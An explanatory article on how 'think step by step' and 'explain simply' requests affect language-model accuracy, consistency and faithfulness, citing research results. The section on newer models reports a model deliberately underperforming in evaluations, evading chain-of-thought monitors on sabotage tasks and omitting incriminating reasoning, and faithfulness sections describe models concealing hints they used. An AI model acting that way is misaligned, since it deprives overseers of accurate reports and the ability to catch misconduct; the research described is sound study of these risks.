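# Asking language models for step-by-step and simplified explanations: effects on reliability

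## What the two kinds of request are, and what reliability means

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people often tell them how to present an answer, with requests such as "think step by step" or "explain it simply". These requests can affect the content of the answer as well as its form. Writing out steps can change which answer the model reaches, while simplifying can remove something the answer needed. Either request can also change how readily a reader believes the answer, whether or not it is correct.

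### How a model produces a reply

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next item. In their example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and computes new probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all". The most likely next word is now "the", at 0.77. The model repeats this process until it produces a marker that ends the text.

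The items in this loop are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. As a rough guide for English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 75 words. The prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. Companies usually put a system prompt before it, containing standing instructions that the user does not see. The minimal example in Jurafsky and Martin's book tells the model to answer "concisely and correctly", so a model can be instructed to be brief even if the user didn't ask for brevity.

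Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Chatbots mostly draw tokens at random instead, with more probable tokens drawn more often. A setting called temperature, τ, adjusts the probabilities. The model gives each token i a raw score u_i, and the probability of that token is exp(u_i/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u_j/τ) over all tokens j. At τ = 1 the word "all" keeps its probability of 0.44; at τ = 0.5 it rises to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. Random drawing is one reason the same question can get different answers on different days. A single different token early in a reply can change the rest, since every later token depends on the earlier ones.

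### The step-by-step request

From about 2020, a popular way to give a model a task was to include a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Zero-shot prompting uses an instruction and no examples. The examples in a few-shot prompt seem to help mainly by showing the model the task and the expected form of the output. According to Jurafsky and Martin, even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

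Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added reasoning steps to the example solutions in few-shot prompts. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only "The answer is 11" as the solution. The new version first states that Roger started with 5 balls, that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model must then work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After the example without steps, the model answered 27. After the example with steps, it wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

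A chain of thought (CoT) is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, and a reply without these steps is a direct answer. Few-shot CoT prompting gives the model worked examples that include such steps. Wei and colleagues wrote eight of these examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of math word problems.

*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, cites a forerunner of the idea, the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models write intermediate computations, mostly for tasks involving programs. Other groups had trained models on written-out solutions. Wei and colleagues did no training and changed only the prompt.

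Later in 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima, Gu and colleagues, dropped the examples and added one sentence after the question, "Let's think step by step." In the paper's illustration, a juggler has 16 balls, half of them golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. When prompted to give a number directly, the model answered that there were 8 blue golf balls. With the added sentence, it calculated that there were 8 golf balls, then that 4 of those were blue. This method, called zero-shot CoT, raised accuracy severalfold on some arithmetic tests. Reynolds and McDonell had tried a similar sentence in 2021, about splitting the problem into steps, but had not measured its effect across a range of tasks.

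The original procedure differs slightly from what people now do in a chat window. Kojima and colleagues put the sentence at the start of the model's reply, and the model continued from there. They then called the model again with the question, the generated steps, and a closing phrase ("Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is") that prompted it to give a number they could score. A chat user who types "think step by step" is instead giving the model an instruction, and has to find the answer in the text.

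### The request for a simple explanation

Requests for simplicity have no comparable fixed formula. Someone who writes "Explain simply how this medicine works" may want fewer words, easier words, less detail, or a text for a particular audience, and will often want several of these without having thought about which. A text can meet one of these demands and not another. "It inhibits platelet aggregation" is short but hard to read, while a page of everyday comparisons is easy to read but long. Two leaflets can match in length and reading level while one of them omits a warning about drinking alcohol. Naming an audience also affects what the text covers, because the writer will think a ten-year-old and a nurse need to know different things.

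An experiment that compares a plain question with the same question plus "explain it simply" therefore reveals little about causes. If the answers get worse, any of the four demands could be responsible, so researchers have to vary one and hold the others constant. A brevity instruction, such as "answer briefly", asks for a short reply. A plain-language request, such as "explain it to a ten-year-old", asks for easy wording or a low reading level, or specifies a lay audience. A strict word limit leaves less room for steps. Easy wording still leaves room for them but risks overgeneralization, which is making a claim broader than its source supports. For example, "the drug lowered blood pressure in most adults in the trial" becomes "the drug lowers blood pressure".

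Shortening an explanation can mean cutting the words around a calculation or cutting the calculation itself. Wei and colleagues tested the first kind of cut in one variation, where they replaced several short sentences in their worked examples with two compact lines of arithmetic. The terse version still beat direct answers by a large margin on LaMDA 137B, a Google model of the time.

### Steps before the answer, explanation after it

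A model writes in one direction and takes its own earlier words as input, so an explanation can affect the answer only if it comes first. Let q be the prompt, s the steps, a the answer, and e an explanation written after the answer. If the steps come first, the model draws s from P(s | q) and then a from P(a | q, s), so the answer depends on the steps. If the answer comes first, the model draws a from P(a | q) and then e from P(e | q, a). After writing "27 apples", for example, the model can defend or contradict that answer in its explanation, but it can't change it.

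This second kind of explanation is post-hoc, meaning that it comes after the answer is fixed and cannot change it. Explanations in earlier research were typically post-hoc, and Wei and colleagues chose the term "chain of thought" partly to mark the difference.

One experiment tested whether the reasoning has to come before the answer, using worked examples that gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, both LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, a larger Google model, scored about the same as they did when the examples contained no reasoning. The prompts still contained the reasoning, so if the examples helped merely by calling up relevant knowledge, they should have helped in either order. The experiment covers only math problems and models from 2022, though the argument from left-to-right generation does not depend on either.

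A model that can change its answer can also make it worse. Kojima and colleagues found cases in which a model reached the correct result, kept writing unnecessary steps, and ended with a wrong one.

In ordinary use, people often don't control whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. Someone who asks a question, gets an answer and then types "explain that step by step" is asking for a post-hoc explanation. The explanation may reach a different result, but that is a second answer, and it doesn't help someone who has already acted on the first. When the question and the request for an explanation are in the same prompt, the explanation can affect the answer only if the reply gives the reasoning first. The wording of the request can affect the answer in either order, because it is part of q.

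Steps written before an answer influence it, but they may not fully explain it. Their faithfulness is the degree to which they reflect what determined the answer. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but they left a full description of the underlying computation as an open question.

### What the instruction means to a reasoning model

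The models in both 2022 papers gave direct answers unless a prompt led them to write out steps. Many current systems are reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before answering, whether or not anyone asks for it. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, from the period of GPT-5.5, gives the trace's length as anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of the 1,186 generated tokens are reasoning. OpenAI does not show developers the raw trace, but they can request a summary.

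Developers can set how much of this reasoning a model does. GPT-5.5 defaults to "medium" and can be set to "none". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists settings from "low" to "max" for its newer flagship, but not "none". Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes reasoning in its Claude models as adaptive, with the amount varying from request to request.

The instruction "think step by step", which got models to write out steps in 2022, now often goes to models that would have written them anyway. In *Reasoning best practices*, a guide written for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI calls the instruction unnecessary and warns that it can sometimes hinder. Anthropic similarly advised developers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking to start by removing chain-of-thought instructions from their prompts. This is manufacturers' guidance, not a controlled comparison, and newer models have since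 replaced the ones it covers.

The most likely effect of a step-by-step instruction on a reasoning model is that the visible reply lays out steps for the reader. Those steps may appear before the answer and still be post-hoc, because the hidden trace has already reached the answer. However, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, and a model with its reasoning set to "none" is in roughly the same position as models were in 2022. The instruction "Answer in one word" once ruled out a chain of thought, but a one-word reply can now follow thousands of tokens that the user never sees.

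### Four measures of reliability

People call an answer reliable for several different reasons, and a prompt can improve one of them while harming another.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of answers that are correct | A model solves 80 of 100 problems: 80% |
| Consistency | How often a model gives the same answer when the same question is repeated | Over ten tries it answers 9 apples eight times and 27 twice |
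| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right | Of the answers it gives as "90% sure", about nine in ten are right |
| Coverage | The share of the necessary information that an answer includes | A leaflet gives three of the five warnings a patient needs: 60% |

Consistency is the kind of reliability most easily confused with accuracy. Under greedy decoding, a model can give the same wrong answer every time, which makes it consistent but not accurate. The two founding papers relied on greedy decoding for their main results, so their figures measure accuracy and are little guide to what happens when a user asks again. Researchers at Wharton, the business school, distinguished the two when they tested chain-of-thought prompting on 198 PhD-level science questions. They scored models against several standards, from a simple majority of correct answers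 to zero tolerance for errors. A model that gets a question right on six tries out of ten passes the majority standard but fails the strictest one.

Coverage matters most for simplified answers, because they can leave out the point that mattered even when every sentence is true. Calibration can stay the same while accuracy falls, if the model's stated confidence falls too. A reader who is told "I am 60% sure" by a model that is right 60% of the time still knows how much checking to do.

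None of the four measures how convincing a text is. Kojima and colleagues give an example from a multiple-choice test of common sense, which asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. When the model answered directly, it chose "child's room", which matches the answer key. With the step-by-step sentence, it reasoned that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it answered "house". The key is debatable, but a reader without it would find nothing in those steps to object to. In a cruder case, small models produced chains of thought that Wei and colleagues describe as "fluent but illogical", and these models scored lower with the steps than without them.

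Persuasiveness therefore has to be measured separately, by testing readers. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that readers judge to be correct. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether explanations raise this rate, because accuracy scores do not measure how readers judge answers. The same caution applies when the reader is an automatic judge, a language model that grades another model's output, because its grades can reflect an answer's style as well as its correctness.

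## How writing out steps can change an answer

Written steps can change a model's answer because the text it writes becomes part of its input for the tokens that follow. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network then computes with it. The last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. A longer text gives attention more information to gather, but the number of layers stays the same however hard the question is. A model with 40 layers does 40 rounds of computation to produce the next token, whether the text so far is "2 + 2 =" or a page of algebra.

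If the model writes "6 liters" partway through a problem, the 6 becomes part of its input. The model starts again at the first layer for the next token with that result already available, so it can use its next 40 rounds for the following step. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe this as a gain in "effective depth". The longest sequence of operations that can lead to the answer grows in proportion to the number of tokens the model writes.

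Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the use of looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra. A looped transformer sends a token through the same layers several times. This adds computation without adding text, so the model can do more of the working before it writes anything down.

### The probability of an answer

With q for the prompt, s for the steps and a for the answer, as before, the chance that a model gives a particular answer is:

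p(a | q) = Σₛ p(s | q) × p(a | q, s)

Here p(s | q) is the chance that the model writes the chain s, and p(a | q, s) is the chance that it gives the answer a after that chain. Σₛ adds up the products of these two chances over every chain the model could write.

Suppose a model includes an important detail in 70% of its reasoning chains and omits it from the other 30%. It answers correctly 95% of the time when the chain includes the detail and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Its overall chance of answering correctly is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05, or 68%.

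A direct answer fits the same formula, with an empty chain. Adding "Let's think step by step" shifts probability from the empty chain to chains that contain some working. This raises accuracy if the model is right more often after the working than without it, and lowers accuracy if the working tends to go wrong.

### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve with a given number of written steps. Earlier proofs had shown that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle at any input length. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, TC⁰ excludes some tasks that look simple, such as deciding whether a network of one-way streets contains a route between two points, or simulating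 every finite-state machine, a device that reads a list one item at a time and remembers only its current state. Following the ball in a shell game is a task of this second type. Each swap is easy to follow, but the ball's position after it depends on all the earlier swaps.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more; still not the one-way street problem |
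| About n | Every finite-state machine |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof shows explicitly how a transformer can simulate a finite-state machine. After reading the input, the transformer writes the machine's starting state as a token, which enters the first layer as the latest token in the text. Attention retrieves the next input symbol, the feed-forward network applies the machine's rule to the state and the symbol, and the transformer writes the new state. It repeats this for each symbol, so an input of n symbols takes n + 1 written tokens. In the shell game, the transformer would write which cup holds the ball at the start and after every swap.

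Feng and colleagues proved a similar result for two kinds of school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To keep each number a single token, they used whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime, as hours do on a clock. Under the same type of conjecture, a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly answer such problems of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in that length. When the model writes out the steps, five layers are enough to solve the arithmetic problems correctly, and four are enough for the equations. The obstacle is the order of the calculations rather than their total amount, because some operations need the results of others and a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number in sequence.

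Published results still support the limit on direct answers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought fall within TC⁰. It also notes that transformers with chains of unlimited length can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

All of these theorems are about what a network could do with some setting of its weights, and training may never find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their positive results do not imply that transformers learn to use steps effectively. Their constructions also rely on an idealized form of attention and a generalized version of one standard component. The negative results do apply to trained models, because training cannot find a setting of the weights that solves a problem if none exists. But they concern inputs of ever-growing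 length, and a large model may well be able to answer directly every sum its users type.

Feng and colleagues tested part of this gap by training small transformers from scratch, with a million examples in each training set. Models with only three layers became almost perfect at arithmetic, equations and two standard programming problems when trained on worked solutions. For equations in five unknowns, a perfect score meant writing a correct solution of roughly 500 tokens every time. Models trained only on questions and final answers mostly stayed below 60%, even with five layers. So models can learn the step-by-step method when their training includes a great many correct examples of it. Feng and colleagues leave open why a short phrase in a prompt should bring out that method in a general-purpose chatbot.

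### Facts that rarely appear together

Limited depth can't be the whole explanation, because steps may also help with questions that need hardly any calculation. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but a page on France seldom describes the weather in Paris. A model trained on such pages estimates the links from France to Paris and from Paris to its climate well, but estimates the direct link between France and an oceanic climate poorly. If it first writes "the capital of France is Paris", it can use the two links it has learned.

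Let A be the country, B its capital and C the climate. If knowing A doesn't help you predict C once you know B, then P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A). The intermediate step would add nothing for a model with perfect estimates, because both sides of the equation would give the same result. The step helps a trained model because its estimates of P(C | B) and P(B | A) are more accurate than its direct estimate of P(C | A).

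Prystawski and colleagues built artificial worlds of 100 yes/no variables, some of which influenced others, and trained small language models on a million samples from each world. They never included certain pairs of related variables in the same sample. They then asked the models to predict one variable in such a pair from the other, either immediately or after writing values for other variables.

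Writing out intermediate values clearly improved the predictions when each training sample had shown a small group of variables that influenced one another. It didn't help much when samples had shown nearly all the variables together, and writing out irrelevant variables didn't help either. Without steps, the models tended to predict from how common each value was overall and ignore the evidence in the question. For pairs of variables that had appeared together in training, direct predictions were already almost perfect, so steps could add little.

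These worlds are far simpler than language, but the result suggests that, for everyday questions, asking for steps should help little when the answer appears alongside the question in thousands of documents, and more when the question connects two subjects people rarely discuss together.

### The orange-drink problem

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem that shows how the position of the answer can make a difference. Someone has 10 liters of orange drink that is two-thirds water and wants to add it to 15 liters of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. One liter of the orange drink spills during pouring. How much water is in the remaining 24 liters?

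After the spill, 9 liters of orange drink are left, and two-thirds of that is 6 liters of water. Three-fifths of 15 liters is 9 liters of water. The total is 6 + 9 = 15 liters of water.

Pushkin and colleagues gave two models only the problem, without asking for steps. Mathstral-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, began with the water in the original 10 liters, calculated the 9 liters of water in the pineapple drink, accounted for the spill, and ended with 6 + 9 = 15. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of about the same size, began with "16 liters". The explanation that followed was correct at first, adding 6 liters of water from the orange drink and 9 from the pineapple drink to get 15. The model then subtracted the spilled liter a second time to get 14, calculated the liquid that wasn't water, and finally returned to 16.

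Llama could evidently do the arithmetic, but it had given 16 as its answer before writing any of it out, and that number was part of the input for every later token. Its text doesn't show where the 16 came from. Leaving out the spill gives 15⅔, which rounds to 16, but this explanation is a guess because the model never wrote that calculation down.

The example is only an illustration, since Pushkin and colleagues chose the problem to show the difference and note that Llama sometimes writes good solutions without being prompted to. But across their full test, adding "Let's think step by step" raised Llama's accuracy.

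### How errors build up, and what corrects them

Each written step can also introduce a mistake. If a solution has ten steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. For 50 steps, it is about 36%. To get all ten steps right 98% of the time, a model would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

A wrong step can lead to a wrong answer because the model uses it as input for later steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by inserting mistakes into a model's written steps and letting it continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written steps, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among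 the options, and chose 4.67%, even though the question still gave the correct figure of 24%.

The 82% figure assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, but many reasoning models recheck their work. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) identifies a type of sentence in reasoning traces whose only function is to reassess what came just before, such as "Wait, hold on, is that correct?" If checks fix half of all mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of ten correct steps rises to about 90%. But if checks also replace one in a hundred correct steps with a wrong one, the error rate goes back to about 2%, because there are 49 correct steps for every mistake. Rechecking therefore improves reliability only if the model is good at telling its mistakes from its correct steps.

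Another remedy is to have the model solve the problem several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and take the most common answer. If each attempt is right 82% of the time and the attempts fail independently, a majority of three is right 91% of the time and a majority of five about 96%. This voting approximates the sum in the formula above, since each attempt draws one chain s and the share of votes for an answer estimates p(a | q).

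Voting across several attempts finds the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. Suppose each attempt is right only 40% of the time and all the wrong attempts agree with one another. A majority of five is then right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Prystawski and colleagues explain that averaging over more chains of reasoning reduces random variation, and the error that remains is mostly bias. If a model misreads a question the same way every time, more votes won't correct the error.

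### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A correct chain followed by a correct answer looks the same whether or not the model used the chain. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) illustrates this with three expressions, where the second should follow from the first and the third from the second. A model can write the right second expression but still compute the third directly from the first, which the paper calls skip-step reasoning. To detect this, researchers have to change the written step and see whether the answer changes.

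Lanham and colleagues tested how much written reasoning affects a model's answers, using a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight multiple-choice tests. They collected 100 chains of reasoning for each problem, averaging four sentences, cut each chain off after every sentence, and asked the model to answer from what was left. The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

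| Test | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Dependence on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The score in the last column would be 0 if the model always gave the same answer wherever the researchers cut the chain. It is close to 0 on ARC Easy, where the model's answer was nearly always settled before it began writing its reasoning, so the chain was post-hoc in effect. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

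Two further experiments tested why writing out steps helps. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the written steps with rows of dots, accuracy did not rise on any of the tests. The dots gave the model extra tokens to compute over but stored no intermediate results, so extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. When they had a model reword the steps, accuracy stayed about the same, which counts against the idea that the original wording encoded hidden information.

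Truncation shows whether the steps affected the answer, but not whether something outside them did too. To test for that, researchers add a cue to the prompt that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favors option B. If the model switches to B, the cue influenced it, and a faithful chain should mention the cue. Turpin and colleagues used hidden cues of this kind in 2023. According to later work on faithfulness, models often left such cues out and gave other reasons for their answers.

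In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave hints to reasoning models and checked whether the models disclosed them in their reasoning traces. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that they did in 1–20% of cases. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a much larger test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose files anyone can download. In the 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the answer, the models mentioned the hint only in the reasoning trace 55.4% of the time, only in the visible reply 0.5% of the time, and in neither 11.8% of the time. That leaves about 32% of cases in which they mentioned it in both.

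By that count, the models acknowledged the hint in their traces in nearly 88% of cases, far above the range Chen and colleagues reported. The models and hints differed, and the standard for counting an acknowledgement may have too, so neither result shows how honest reasoning models are in general. The gap between trace and reply is easier to interpret because it comes from the same models on the same questions. Someone who read only the replies would have seen no acknowledgement of the hint in about two out of three cases.

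A chain of thought that leaves out a hint the model used isn't necessarily unfaithful, because the written steps can still affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by taking chains that fail the hint test, replacing them with three dots, and asking the model for its answer again. If the answer changes, the chain was helping to produce it. Failing the hint test therefore shows that the chain is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer, but not that the model ignored its own steps.

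### Contradictory answers to mirrored questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, which people rarely put in their prompts on purpose. They asked ordinary comparison questions in both orders, with an instruction to think step by step. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

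The full experiment covered 4,834 pairs and 15 models, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two orders and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
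| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

The reasoning models did much better, though none had a rate of zero. Longer reasoning did not always help. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate went up slightly, because it invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had declined for lack of information at the lower limit.

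The contradictions don't prove that the model produced reasons to fit an answer it had already reached. Changing the order of a question might lead the model to recall different facts, and so to give a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this possibility but favor rationalization, partly because they could detect some of the yes-or-no bias inside the models before the reasoning began. The low rates in the table also cover only one form of unfaithfulness, and they exclude cases where a model answers both questions correctly without using its written reasoning.

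### Results for newer models

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that corrupts one step in a chain, removes everything after it, and measures the effect on the answer. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a test of this type found that steps lose their influence 70–85% of the way through a chain. The same paper cites evidence that a common training method, which rewards models only for correct final answers, lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while leaving accuracy unchanged. Such a reward doesn't depend on whether the model uses the steps it writes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes other training methods that can encourage faithfulness by rewarding chains whose important steps affect the prediction.

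Developers monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehavior, so faithfulness has become a practical safety question. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

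OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. However, monitorability also declined in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. These tests measure whether a chain reveals misconduct and don't show how often Astra's written steps misrepresent how it solved a math problem.

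### Hard problems and easy ones

The faithfulness results are compatible with the idea that written steps help a model compute. A person can multiply 6 by 7 from memory and, if asked, write out an addition that played no part in the answer. But the same person can't multiply two six-digit numbers without writing something down. Similarly, if a problem needs more sequential work than an ordinary transformer can do in one pass through its layers, the model has to write out intermediate results, because only the text carries them back to the first layer.

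Lanham and colleagues' data fit this account. The written steps mattered most on AQuA, where the model got only 28% of problems right without them, and least on ARC Easy, where it got 96% right without them. Their models also gave less faithful reasoning on easier versions of addition problems. OpenAI reasons similarly about Astra. It has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

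Even for hard problems, the argument shows only that a model must write out some intermediate results, and a chain that contains them can still be misleading about other things. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that reached correct answers to difficult math problems by using a plainly illogical step, which they presented as sound. The same models classified the step as illogical when the researchers showed it to them separately. On a multiple-choice test, a model can also guess the answer to a problem it can't solve.

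Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks, presumably because they could do more of the work without writing it down. Looped transformers could increase how much work models do this way. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning no longer appears in readable text.

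## How much "think step by step" improves accuracy

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and their main model's accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Pushkin and colleagues later tried the same sentence on the same test with three models from 2024. Accuracy rose by 14.1 percentage points for one model and by only 2.3 for each of the other two. The newer models already answered 67% to 89% of the problems correctly without the added sentence, partly because they tend to write out a solution without being asked.

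### The gains of 2022

Wei and colleagues compared worked examples with and without steps. These are some of their results on GSM8K:

| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| UL2 20B | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Step-by-step reasoning at least doubled the large models' scores and did little or nothing for the small ones. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from a 4-foot wire. Both PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B wrote out their working. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 without converting feet to inches and answered 24. PaLM 540B converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

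Easier problems gained less. On ASDiv, another set of word problems, PaLM 540B scored 72.1% with examples that showed only answers, and adding steps to the examples raised that by 1.8 points. On problems that needed a single operation, the change was very small or negative. Wei and colleagues concluded that steps help most when the task is hard and has several stages, the model is large, and increasing the model's size alone would improve results little.

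Kojima and colleagues got much of this gain without any examples. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of the GPT-3 version they tested from 17.7% to 78.7%. Accuracy was 93.0% with eight worked examples that showed the steps, and 33.8% with eight examples that didn't. The added sentence did not improve accuracy on either of their two commonsense tests.

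One of those commonsense results shows that a scoring method can create a false gain. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that require several facts, so guessing should get about half of them right. The model scored 12.7% without the sentence and 54.8% with it, but this 42-point gain disappeared when the researchers changed the phrase they used to draw out the final answer. With the new phrase, the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it. The original phrase had presumably led to many replies that the scoring method couldn't read as the right yes or no. On MultiArith, the same change made little difference, so the large gain there was real.

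### Different wordings of the instruction

Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 ways of starting the model's reply, using MultiArith and the same version of GPT-3. These are nine of them:

| Opening of the reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
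| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

The model scored 17.7% without any such opening, so irrelevant text didn't help. The score for "First," suggests that an explicit request to think isn't necessary. A reply that begins with "First," naturally continues with the first step of a solution.

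"Let's think step by step" scored highest on one model and one test, where it beat "First," by only 1.4 points. Later experiments found little difference between step-by-step prompts, so there is no good reason to search for a better wording.

### Mathematics, symbols and everything else

Most of the early evidence came from math problems, so it did not show whether step-by-step prompts help with other questions. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, containing 1,218 comparisons in total.

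| Type of task | Average gain from steps, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if people agree on a natural formal system for solving it, as they do for 12 × 4. A riddle about where on a river an upright cup would catch water has no such system. Many problems fall in between, such as murder mysteries. A simple rule may identify the killer as the person with a motive, the means and an opportunity, but deciding who had a motive takes common sense.

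Published papers cover only what researchers chose to test, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own experiments with 14 models and 20 sets of questions. They told the models either to think step by step or to answer immediately. Thinking step by step raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, which contains competition problems. On questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, the two prompts gave nearly the same accuracy.

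Thirteen of the question sets tested knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning. Sprague and colleagues found a statistically significant gain from step-by-step prompting in 59 of the 182 pairings of a model with one of these sets, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Of those 59 gains, 26 came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad exams that include mathematics. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's reply. Users can usually tell in advance whether a question will need a calculation.

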